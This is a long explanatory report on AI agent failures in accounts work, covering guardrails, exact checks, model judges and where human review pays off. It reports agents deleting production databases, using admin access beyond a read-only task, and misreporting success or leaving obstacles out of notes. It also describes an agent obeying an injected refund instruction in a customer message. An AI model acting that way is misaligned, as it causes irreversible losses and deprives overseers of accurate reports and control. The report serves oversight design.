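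The share of companies with at least one failure is also a poor measure of an agent's error rate. For a company with 1,000 AI tasks a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 75% when about one task in 720 fails. With 100,000 tasks, one failure in about 72,000 is enough. A large company could therefore have a very good agent and still be counted in BSI's 75%.

All four organisations have something to sell. BSI, for example, published an AI management standard in 2023 and certifies companies to it, so organisations without an AI governance programme are potential customers, and BSI reports that only 38% have one. The figures may still be accurate, but the commercial interest is a reason to ask how broadly a survey defined "failure", since a broad definition produces a more alarming headline.

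Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. In Sinch's survey, the share that had withdrawn an agent rose to 81% among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes this to better monitoring, which lets such companies see failures sooner. Kroll found the opposite pattern for AI security incidents, which affected 89% of the companies with the least mature cyber security and 54% of those with the most mature. Both findings can be true, because companies withdraw agents after noticing problems, while good security prevents some incidents. But Morris's explanation also suits Sinch, which sells communications technology, and the survey can't rule out that companies with mature guardrails run riskier agents.

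The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* includes only breaches that organisations "were able to identify and willing to report", and every survey of this kind has the same limit. This matters especially for a claim by the AI vendor ChatSee, whose study of more than 10,000 failures observed at companies between 2023 and 2026 found that hallucination made up less than 10% of them. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, concludes that the focus on hallucination is increasingly misplaced and that the real problem has moved to carrying out tasks and handing cases over to a person (escalation).

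Neither the Kiro deletion nor the PocketOS deletion was mainly due to invented facts, and on the benchmark *Claw-Anything* hallucinations were much rarer than failures to act correctly on the records. But a log of failures includes only those that somebody noticed, and people notice some kinds far more easily than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 failures, 400 are hallucinations and 600 are problems of execution or escalation. If a company notices 10% of the hallucinations and 80% of the other failures, its log will contain 40 hallucinations and 480 other failures. Hallucinations will make up about 8% of the log, although they were 40% of the failures.

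The marketing agency Digital Applied attributes about 35% of the public incidents in its catalogue for the first half of 2026 to hallucination. It is a weak source, but the difference between the two collections is about what one would expect, because public catalogues depend on what reaches the news. Invented court cases reach it easily because judges publish their decisions. A company's own logs contain many stalled tasks and unanswered customers that no newspaper would report.

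The share of failures attributed to hallucination also depends on the definition used. The PocketOS deletion could count as a hallucination under Lin and colleagues' broad definition, which includes plausible but flawed plans. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, whether it counts would depend on what the agent's instructions and records contained. Someone sorting failures by their visible effect would classify it as data loss.

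Incident databases repeat the errors of early press reports. The OECD entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose text is AI-generated, reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery and lists the industry as real estate. The news report in the AI Incident Database also describes PocketOS as facing weeks of reconstruction. A researcher totaling losses from such entries would count PocketOS's data as permanently lost.

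### Errors that nobody reports

Each of these cases became public because the error hurt someone who had a reason to complain. Rental companies couldn't see their bookings, Moffatt wanted his refund, and the airline's lawyers in *Mata* stood to gain from finding fake citations. Much of what an agent produces in an office is not read by anyone with a similar reason to find and report errors.

Reviewers have particular trouble with plausible errors. Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent how much the company owes its suppliers at the end of the month. The right answer is $421,600, but the agent writes $412,600. No program crash or customer call reveals the mistake. Because the figure is close to last month's, she uses it to decide how much cash to keep, and next month she judges the new figure against it. A total of $4 would have done less harm because she would have rejected it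 at once.

Payments can go wrong just as silently. A supplier who receives $4,800 twice has less reason to call than one who receives nothing, so a company will tend to hear about missed payments sooner than duplicates. Suppliers also have little reason to call when they are paid early, as Harlow Seating would be if an agent read its 30-day terms as 14 days. Paying $4,800 sixteen days early costs about $13 if the company could otherwise earn 6% a year on the money. Over 1,000 invoices of the same size, the mistake would cost about $12,600, more than two duplicate payments of $4,800.

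## Automatic checks and guardrails

A program can catch early payments at almost no cost by comparing every payment date with the supplier's terms. Companies can put many programs like this around an agent. Some are guardrails, which block, limit or change what the agent may do, and others test its work. These programs differ mainly in how much they guarantee.

| Kind of check | Example for the invoice agent | What it guarantees |
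|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent's actions | Its login can pay only approved bank accounts | No payment goes to any other account, whatever the model writes |
| Exact check | The total equals quantity times price | The arithmetic is right |
| Check of support | The contract gives 14-day terms, as the agent's note says | The source agrees with the note, if the comparison is right |
| Judgement by another model | A second model reads the trajectory and looks for mistakes | Nothing, though some errors become less likely to get through |

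Checks with stronger guarantees cover fewer kinds of mistakes. A limit on which bank accounts an agent can use completely prevents only one kind, while a second model can comment on anything but offers a weaker guarantee.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

An instruction such as "never create a vendor" works only if the model reads it and follows it. A permission doesn't depend on either. The company gives the agent its own login, and the accounting software refuses anything that this login isn't allowed to do. The invoice agent needs to read orders and receipts, enter invoices and schedule payments to approved accounts. It doesn't need to edit bank details or delete anything. With that login, it could not have paid the supplier with new bank details on the fortieth invoice, even though compaction had dropped the finance manager's rule. (The token in the PocketOS case had no such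 restriction.)

Permissions don't check whether a payment is correct. The software would allow the second payment to Harlow Seating because it would go to an approved account.

Spending caps limit the size of a loss, but a cap high enough for ordinary work may be too high to stop a single error. If an agent pays sixty invoices of $4,800 a day, its daily cap must be at least $288,000 to avoid blocking legitimate payments, and a cap that high would let a wrong payment of $4,800 through.

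A cap on each purchase order is much tighter. Order 7731 is for $4,800, so once the company has paid that amount against it, the software can refuse to pay more. This would stop a second payment for the chairs whether the agent had invented the duplicate search, lost its result or misjudged invoice 2291-B. The cap would also work if the agent had written supplier 4417 instead of 4471, because the order number would be the same. The cap wouldn't help if an invoice had no purchase order, or if a colleague had already paid for the chairs by company card.

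A test environment lets the agent try an action on a copy of the accounts. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing such a dry run and comparing the predicted change with the safety rules before an agent acts on a live system. For one invoice, the copy should show a new entry and a scheduled payment. If it also shows an edited vendor record, the harness can stop the agent. This comparison can't expose a duplicate payment, because a correct payment produces the same list of changes. This position paper by four Google engineers contains no measurements, but it suggests a useful one, the share of runs in which a check intercepts an error and the agent then recovers.

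Companies can also introduce changes in stages. Suppose the accounts department switches to a new model and lets it handle 20 invoices before giving it the rest. If the model gets one invoice in 50 wrong, those 20 have only a 33% chance of including an error. A trial of 150 invoices would have a 95% chance, but somebody would still have to notice the error before the trial ended. Staging works best for faults that affect many cases and show up quickly, such as a wrong currency on every invoice.

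Backups protect the company's records only if the agent's login can't delete the backups. They can restore a vendor list but can't recall a payment or an email. A delay before the bank sends the money gives the other checks time to run, and the company can cancel the payment during that delay at no cost.

### Exact checks

An exact check compares values by a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. Accounts departments used such checks on clerks' work long before they used AI agents.

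The simplest automatic checks test whether a value has the right form. An International Bank Account Number contains two check digits calculated from the rest, so a number that an agent makes up has about a one in 97 chance of passing. But a real account number that belongs to the wrong company will always pass.

Other exact checks confirm that something exists. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined a model's internal predictions when a web agent tried to use a page element that wasn't there. In the later layers, the predictions settled on labels such as "Search" and "Find", which are common on websites but weren't on that page. The harness has a list of the elements on the page, so it can reject such a click before it happens, whatever caused the error.

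Matching compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse receipt. It would have stopped the payment for chairs with no receipt. Matching misses an error that appears in all three documents. If the buyer meant to order 14 chairs and typed 40, the order, the receipt and the invoice will all show 40.

Duplicate detection depends on how the company defines a duplicate. A search for identical invoice numbers would miss 2291-B. A rule that flags any second invoice from one supplier for the same amount would catch it, but would also flag the rent every month. If the rule also required the same order number, it would no longer flag the rent and would still catch the chairs, but it would miss duplicates where the supplier left out the order number.

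The usual exact check for agents that write software is a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the invoice agent writes a program to calculate due dates, and every test uses an invoice dated the 1st or the 15th, the program can pass and still give the wrong due date for an invoice dated 31 January. The fruit-fly analysis passed its test by a similar accident.

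Exact checks can catch some of the mistakes that capable agents still make. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 was generally good at breaking down tasks and using tools, but tended to finish a plausible document before verifying exact identifiers and hard constraints. A few lines of code can check a supplier number against the one on the order more reliably than a model can by rereading both.

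### What a proof checker can do

In mathematics, an exact check can cover a whole task. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. It rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow or if an AI model has cited an invented theorem, which won't be in the checker's library. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof thousands of lines long without trusting the model that wrote it.

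Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, which can be harder than it looks. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 4,800 − 9,600 equals 0. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a payment system pays every bill exactly, and writes the condition as "amount owed minus amount paid equals zero". Paying a $4,800 bill twice meets this condition, so a correct proof would not rule out overpayment.

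A proof checker removes most of the need for human judgement about correctness, because a person only has to check the statement being proved, which usually takes far less work than checking the proof. Most business tasks have no equivalent, partly because nobody has written down a complete statement of what counts as correct. What a company owes, for example, depends on contracts, disputes, discounts and promises, such as the service credit that an account manager offered on a recorded call in Gruenbaum and colleagues' test.

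The other reason is that business records describe events outside the computer. A program can prove that a payment agrees with a receipt for 40 chairs, but the clerk who signed the receipt may have counted only 38. Even a perfect formal version of the company's payment rules would then approve the wrong amount. The company can still pick out the parts of the task that can be stated exactly, such as "never pay more than the order", and have software enforce those.

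### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Agents make many of their claims in ordinary sentences, which no fixed rule can verify. If an agent writes "due in 14 days under the March contract", a program can confirm that the March contract exists and contains the phrase "14 days". But the phrase might come from a clause about returning damaged goods. A person or a model has to read the clause to check that the contract supports the claim.

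To check automatically whether sources support an agent's text, a system usually splits the text into separate claims, finds the source passage behind each, and asks a model whether the passage supports the claim. This is much easier if the agent must cite a page or line for every claim. The check can catch an invented refund rule or a misleading summary of a contract, but it can't catch omissions or errors already in the source, such as payment terms copied from an outdated vendor list.

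A claim can have a source and still be wrong because a later message replaced that source. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces an agent's statements back to the earlier turns that produced them, gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight and reports success. The trace leads to an earlier intention to cancel, which a later instruction should have overridden. A check that looked only for support in the conversation would find the old request and pass the report. For the invoice agent, the check would have to look for anything newer on the same subject, such as an email in which the supplier corrects its invoice.

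### Another model as judge

A second model can check for problems that no rule covers. It might flag that a supplier's email mentions broken chairs, or that the agent's note leaves out the missing receipt. But it is also a language model, so its verdict can be wrong for any of the reasons that the agent's can.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 models as judges of 693 recorded runs from seven kinds of agent. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and in 443 of them the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. The judges had to decide whether each run had gone wrong and, if so, which step was responsible, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The paper uses "hallucination" broadly, to include bad plans and reasoning errors.

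The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The models had the most trouble with tool-use errors, such as a missing tool call or a wrong value in one (for example, searching for 4417 instead of 4471). Liu and colleagues report that the five proprietary models located 11.6% of these errors on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 19.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14.6%.

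Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded easy cases by removing any run on which four judge models had fully agreed. Human annotators at first agreed on the responsible step only 78% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40% on runs of up to five steps to 24% on runs of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 33% to 43%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

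Newer models do somewhat better on similar tests. *CatchBench* (2026) asked judges to name the decisive mistake in failed runs. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the mistake about half the time. The judges saw only about the first 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

How accurately a model can find the step that caused a failure varies widely from one collection of runs to another. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna go through failed runs step by step. It found the responsible step in 16% of cases in one collection and 64% in another, though random guessing scored 26% in the second. They also trained a small program to rank steps, using the internal states of an open model that had read the run. The ranker was right 84% and 91% of the time on two collections when it had trained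 on runs from the same source, but 27–45% of the time on four others. An accounts department might therefore get a good judge by training one on its own agent's failures, but it would need a lot of them, since the 91% result came after training on about 5,000 labelled runs.

Judges can pick the wrong step because an error's consequences are sometimes more conspicuous than the error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible but wrong value in a tool call that leads to a string of error messages and failed retries. A judge that scores each step separately tends to blame the last retry. The paper's method scores every step for signs of error, then adds part of each step's score to the earlier steps it drew on. It estimates which steps those were from a model's attention. In one group of only about 63 runs, the method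 found the right step 48% of the time with a small open model, compared with 40% for the best prompting method.

A company can also find the cause of a failure by experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a failed run, then lets the agent continue to see whether the outcome changes. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The cause is the agent's decision in the step before the refund tool call, which only carries out that decision. In the Harlow case, changing 4417 to 4471 at step 3 and rerunning the later steps would make the duplicate search find the paid invoice. The company has to run the replay on a test copy of the accounts to avoid sending real payments, and repeat it several times because the agent may act differently for unrelated reasons.

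These methods all help to repair an agent after a known failure. A judge that holds suspicious payments has an easier task, because it only has to recognise that something is wrong. Even so, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the wrong runs and 18% of the correct ones.

### Errors that two checks share

Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the second catches 80% of what the first let through, and 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the errors remain. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 20% remain. In general,

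share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, 10% when the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, and 20% when both miss the same errors. For a company with 100 wrong payments a year at $4,800 each, the losses are $19,200, $48,000 and $96,000 respectively.

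Two models can easily make the same mistake because they learned from much of the same text and may be reading the same misleading record. In the Harlow case, a judge model from a different company would see what the agent saw: a matching bank account and a duplicate search that found nothing. Checking different information therefore helps more than using a different model. The supplier's monthly statement, for example, would show that Harlow Seating had received $4,800 twice.

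A company can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting known errors. If it puts 100 wrong invoices through two checks that each catch 80, and only four get past both, the checks are behaving as if independent. AgentHallu can't provide this figure because Liu and colleagues removed the runs on which four judges agreed, including any on which all four made the same mistake.

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported in November that some business leaders in Britain were already having one AI check another's facts. In the survey the article draws on, by the market-research company GWI, 81% of UK business leaders used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The article also reports that 26% had suffered financial losses as a result. If that means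 26% of the 56%, about 15% of all the leaders surveyed had lost money this way.

These figures show that bad AI output reaches important decisions, but they don't show whether cross-checking makes this more or less common. Leaders may have started cross-checking because they had been misled. Measuring how well it works would require counting the errors that the second model caught and missed.

### The cost of false alarms

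Any check that can stop a wrong payment can also stop a correct one. Suppose the company applies a judge with GPT-5's rates to 1,000 invoices, of which ten are wrong. It would flag about six of the wrong ones and 173 of the correct ones, so only about one alarm in 28 would be real. Liu and colleagues' cases are harder than most invoices, and a newer model should do better, but when errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more alarms about correct work than about mistakes.

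Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. If a clerk resolves every alarm correctly, at $5 of staff time each, the roughly 180 alarms cost about $900 and prevent some $30,000 in duplicate payments. If the errors are early payments that lose $13 each, the same alarms save only about $80.

False alarms cause problems besides taking up staff time. A supplier has to wait while somebody looks into a correct invoice, and the company may miss an early-payment discount. If an alarm makes the agent try again, the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one. A clerk who has dismissed 27 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

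Adding checks stops more correct invoices, even when each check is good. If ten independent checks each stop 2% of correct invoices, together they stop about 18%. A company can reduce this share by removing checks that almost never find an error, or by letting a weak check block a payment only when a second check also flags it, though the second option lets more errors through.

### Could automatic checks replace most human review?

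The strongest case for replacing human review with automatic checks begins with volume, because a program compares the ten-thousandth invoice with its purchase order exactly as it compared the first. When the company discovers a new kind of error, it can add a rule that checks every later invoice for it. Restricting what the agent's account can do prevents many of the worst mistakes. The checks don't have to be perfect, since human reviewers also miss errors.

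Good automatic checks can make human review cost more than it saves. In the example at the start, automatic checks stopped half of the agent's errors, and each review saved an average of $12. If better checks stop 90% of the errors, only one payment in 1,000 is still wrong, and the same review saves an average of $2.40 but costs $5. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $4.80 per review. For routine invoices that match an order and a receipt, it seems right for software to do nearly all of the checking.

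The conclusion depends heavily on the 90% catch rate, which a company can't assume because its checks cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To estimate its own rate, the company has to plant errors or have someone examine a random sample of payments that passed.

Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on the size of the payment, which an average over all invoices doesn't show. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, reviewing a $480,000 payment saves $240 on average, enough to justify a $5 review or a much more careful one.

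Rules can also be wrong. A wrong value in a payment rule can affect every invoice until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misremembers one supplier's terms pays only that supplier early. Somebody who understands the business has to write and test the rules and update them when contracts change, so part of the human work moves from reviewing payments to maintaining the checks.

Finally, stopping a payment doesn't settle the invoice. If the warehouse received 38 chairs and the supplier billed for 40, matching will catch the difference within seconds. The company must then decide whether to pay for 38, wait for the other two or dispute the bill, and the answer may depend on a phone call that nobody recorded.

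## Where to place human review

When the supplier has billed for 40 chairs but the warehouse has 38, a person gets involved only because an automatic check stopped the payment. The company could also involve someone earlier or later.

| Checkpoint | For the invoice agent | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the goal and plan | The finance manager confirms which invoices to pay, and in what order | A day's work aimed at the wrong result |
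| Approving an action | An accountant approves a payment before the bank receives it | The whole loss, if the accountant sees the error |
| Handling cases the agent passes on | The agent reports a missing receipt and waits | Errors that the agent or a check has noticed |
| Sampling finished work | An accountant goes through 50 of the week's 1,000 payments | Repeats of an error that turns up in the sample |
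| Auditing records | The company compares the month's payments with suppliers' statements | Further losses, and sometimes the original one if the supplier repays |

### From the plan to the audit

This checkpoint takes little of the reviewer's time because one decision about the plan can cover all sixty of the day's invoices. It would stop an agent that planned to pay bills in order of arrival when the finance manager wanted those with early-payment discounts paid first. It wouldn't catch the wrong supplier number in the Harlow case, because the agent wouldn't have looked up the number yet.

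Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to approve single actions. The 39% rate suggests that users read the plans, but it is not an error rate, because some of those rejections are probably a matter of taste.

Deciding how much to specify in advance is harder. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the team argued over whether to give the agent only the goal and the data or also spell out the intermediate steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but used more tokens with the detailed one. The detailed prompt was also more work to write, and some of the scientists worried that it gave away the solution.

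Approval just before an action is the last chance to avoid the loss altogether, but the accountant has to judge the results of ten earlier steps at once. Coding agents often choose these approval points by type of action. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that require permission. A harness can easily recognise these types, but "running a command" covers both listing a folder and deleting a database.

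A case gets passed on only if someone or something notices a problem. In February, Anthropic published a breakdown of why Claude Code stopped work, based on 500,000 completed turns. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

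That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classifying, and the data can't show how often the agent failed to ask when it should have.

The harness can also pass a case to a person. Claude Code has an automatic check that blocks risky actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An invoice agent's harness could likewise ask a person when the accounting software refuses the same payment three times.

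Sampling is mainly useful for finding out what kinds of error the agent makes and how often. It prevents few errors directly, since most wrong payments fall outside the sample. If 2% of payments share a fault, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and four such weekly samples have a 98% chance. The accountant still has to recognise the fault. The sample also has to include routine payments that passed every check, or the company will never learn how many of those are wrong.

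An audit can use information that didn't exist when the agent acted, such as the supplier's next monthly statement, and can correct the books before the next session copies supplier 4417 from them. But an audit needs records. Passi and Singh advise companies to adopt an agent only if they have access to its logs and there are rules on how long the vendor keeps them.

### When a review is worth its cost

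A company should review an action when

p × c × L > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, and r is the cost of the review, including any delay. Without a review, the average loss per action is p × L. With one, the company pays r and still loses p × (1 − c) × L, because some errors get past the reviewer. The review therefore saves p × c × L.

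Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, an accountant catches 60% of the errors, and a review costs $5. If a wrong payment would lose $4,000, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $4,000, or $48. If the loss would be only $100, the average saving is $1.20, which is less than the review costs. The break-even loss is r/(p × c), or $5/(0.02 × 0.6), which is about $417.

L is the loss from the error, which may be much smaller than the invoice. Paying a $4,000 bill sixteen days early costs about $11. If one error in four loses the full $4,000 and the others are early payments, the average loss is about $1,010, and the review saves about $12.

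Delay can also change whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount for prompt payment, worth $80 on this invoice. If waiting for review forfeits the discount one time in ten, the review cost r rises from $5 to $13, still less than the $48 saving. If waiting always forfeits the discount, r is $85, and the company should pay without a review or hire a faster reviewer.

L is the full amount when the loss can't be undone, and smaller when it can. Suppose a later audit would find and recover nine in ten wrong payments, at $50 of staff time each. The expected loss from a wrong $4,000 payment is then $445, and a review beforehand saves only $5.34. If the money went to a fraudster and none of it could be recovered, the review saves $48. This is the case for reviewing irreversible actions beforehand and leaving most reversible ones to the audit.

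Averages are a poor guide to a loss that the company couldn't survive. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making a $5 million mistake, a review with a 60% catch rate saves an average of $3, so under the rule it isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. An owner who would be bankrupted by the mistake may reasonably want the review anyway. But review would still miss four in ten such mistakes, so it would be better to prevent the agent from making a payment of that size.

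**When p is unknown**, the company can work out how high it must be for review to pay for itself. The threshold is one wrong payment in 480 for a $4,000 loss and one in 12 for a $100 loss. A company with a new agent can rarely rule out an error rate of one in 480, so it should review the large payments. It may soon have enough evidence to skip review of the small ones.

**When c falls as people review more actions**, each extra review makes the others less effective. In a test by Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, reviewing the $4,000 payment would save an average of $13.60 early on and $4 later, less than the review costs.

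A company may do better by reviewing less. Suppose an accountant catches 60% of errors when reviewing 20 payments a day but only 10% when reviewing 200, and that each missed error loses $4,000. If 2% of payments are wrong, 20 reviews save an average of $960 a day for $100 of staff time. Reviewing 200 saves $1,600 but costs $1,000, so the net gain falls from $860 to $600. These catch rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own by planting errors.

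### Deciding which actions go to a person

At an average error rate of 2%, the rule has the accountant review every payment that could lose more than $417, which might be nearly all of this company's payments. But an invoice that matches its order and receipt and goes to a known account is much less likely to be wrong than one with new bank details. The error rates below are invented, and the thresholds assume the same $5 review cost and 60% catch rate.

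| Kind of payment | Chance of error | Review if the possible loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Matches order and receipt, known account | 0.1% | $8,333 |
| Average payment | 2% | $417 |
| New bank details | 10% | $83 |

The $4,800 payment for the chairs would go out without review if everything matched, but would wait for the accountant if the supplier had just changed banks.

Amount is the easiest criterion to apply because the harness can read it from the tool call, but small losses can add up without triggering a review. If an agent pays the same $400 bill twice every month, each payment stays below a $417 threshold, so the company should also set a limit on the running total for each supplier.

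Novelty is a reason to expect a higher p, as with a first invoice from a supplier, a bill that bundles three orders or a recent change of model. But familiar cases can be wrong too. Harlow Storage was already in the vendor list, and the wrong number was also in the books by the following month, so neither would have looked new.

Whether an action can be undone affects L. The company should determine this for each tool in advance, because an agent may not know, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

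An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect, but it separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, and it would probably have been high for the Harlow payment. A low score is a sensible reason to send the accountant an extra invoice, but invoices already selected for their amount or novelty should be reviewed even when the score is high.

A mismatch between the request and the action is another useful signal that a person should review the action. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check stopped it. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be editing a vendor record when its task was only to enter one invoice.

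Published accounts of business practice tend to sort decisions by category and rarely assign them a monetary value. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, describes three categories: work that an agent can do by fixed rules, such as routing packages; exceptions that a person reviews, such as an unusual return; and legal or ethical decisions that a person must make. The consulting company Cognizant requires sign-off on its agents' transactions based on criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. It also has agents that check other agents' work and call in a person when a transaction falls outside the expected scope.

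Neither account includes a catch rate. Choosing what to review by category works well where the law or a contract requires a person to decide. For ordinary payments, it can send a $50 exception to a reviewer while a routine $50,000 payment goes through without review.

### What the reviewer must see

An accountant who receives only "Invoice checked, approve payment?" can do little except trust the agent. A full log is not much better, because it can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

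A review request should contain the proposed change, the source records behind it, the checks that failed and whatever nobody has verified. For the Harlow payment, it might look like this:

| Part of the request | Contents |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Pay $4,800 to supplier 4417, Harlow Storage, due in 14 days |
| Source records | Invoice from Harlow Seating; order 7731, issued to supplier 4471; receipt for 40 chairs |
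| Failed checks | Supplier on the order (4471) differs from supplier on the payment (4417) |
| Not verified | Past payments to supplier 4471, because the duplicate search covered only 4417 |

Even without the failed check, the accountant would see both supplier names. The last row is the easiest to forget, since an agent that overlooked a step is unlikely to list it. The harness can fill in much of that row by comparing a list of required checks with the agent's tool calls. It should take the other rows directly from the records too, because an agent can leave known obstacles out of its note. Passi and Singh similarly call explanations that models write after the fact a poor substitute for reliable records.

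Sometimes a single plot is enough to expose a problem. One of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look right when an agent had shifted every label by one video frame. For invoices, a chart of one supplier's monthly payments would make a second $4,800 payment stand out, but it wouldn't expose a payment sent to the wrong sister company.

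The reviewer also needs to be able to act on a problem. Passi and Singh recommend that companies specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or rerun it, and that they count this as part of the person's job. Leiva adds that stopping the agent must carry no penalty, or nobody will do it. For example, an accountant whose manager counts payments approved per hour has a reason to approve payments rather than stop the agent.

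### Widening and narrowing an agent's authority

A company can begin with an agent that only drafts payments, then let it make small ones without approval, and raise the limit as evidence of its accuracy accumulates. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the review rule's break-even point, the company needs about 35 consecutive correct invoices for a possible loss of $100, about 180 for $500 and about 1,440 for $4,000.

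Those figures hold only if the reviewer finds every error during the trial. If the reviewer catches only 60%, then finding no errors in 1,440 invoices shows only that fewer than about one in 290 is wrong, which isn't enough for the $4,000 limit. The trial therefore needs more careful checking than the ordinary work that follows. It should also use invoices like the ones the agent will handle alone, since results from 1,440 bills for office paper would be little evidence of how well it handles construction contracts.

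Few companies publish the evidence behind such decisions. Cognizant's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that the company delegates more to its agents as it trusts them more, but the article gives no error rate or test that an agent must pass. Anthropic reported that its own staff's success rate with Claude Code on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Those figures suggest that staff could step in less often without getting worse results, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

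Individual users often widen an agent's authority without a trial. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for its automatic check, but they should concern any company whose staff can switch off its approval rules.

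After an incident, a company has to decide how much authority to take back. One wrong payment in 3,000 is far below one in 480, so the average alone wouldn't justify a return to reviewing everything. But the same kind of error may recur. After the Harlow payment, the accountant could review every invoice from suppliers that share a bank account until the company adds a check that the supplier number matches the order. A bigger failure may justify a broader response, such as the extra sign-off that newspapers reported at Amazon and Amazon denied. A new model or rewritten instructions would also be a reason to lower the limit for a time, because the trial measured the old set-up.

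People can take work back from an agent only if they can still do it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that staff lose this ability as the system takes over the work that kept them in practice, and proposes that they regularly work without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot. The accounts department, for example, could process a few invoices by hand each week.

### What EU law requires

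Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

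The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover a company's use of an agent to pay suppliers' invoices. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds biometrics, access to essential services, migration and the administration of justice. The same company could come under Article 14 if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

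These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

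The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the duty about automation bias on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes. A provider can warn an accounts department about over-reliance, but the department decides how many payments one clerk approves in an hour. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues against a different kind of rule, saying that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 of the Act largely avoids this objection because it requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't prescribe a pattern of review.

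Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* (2016), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

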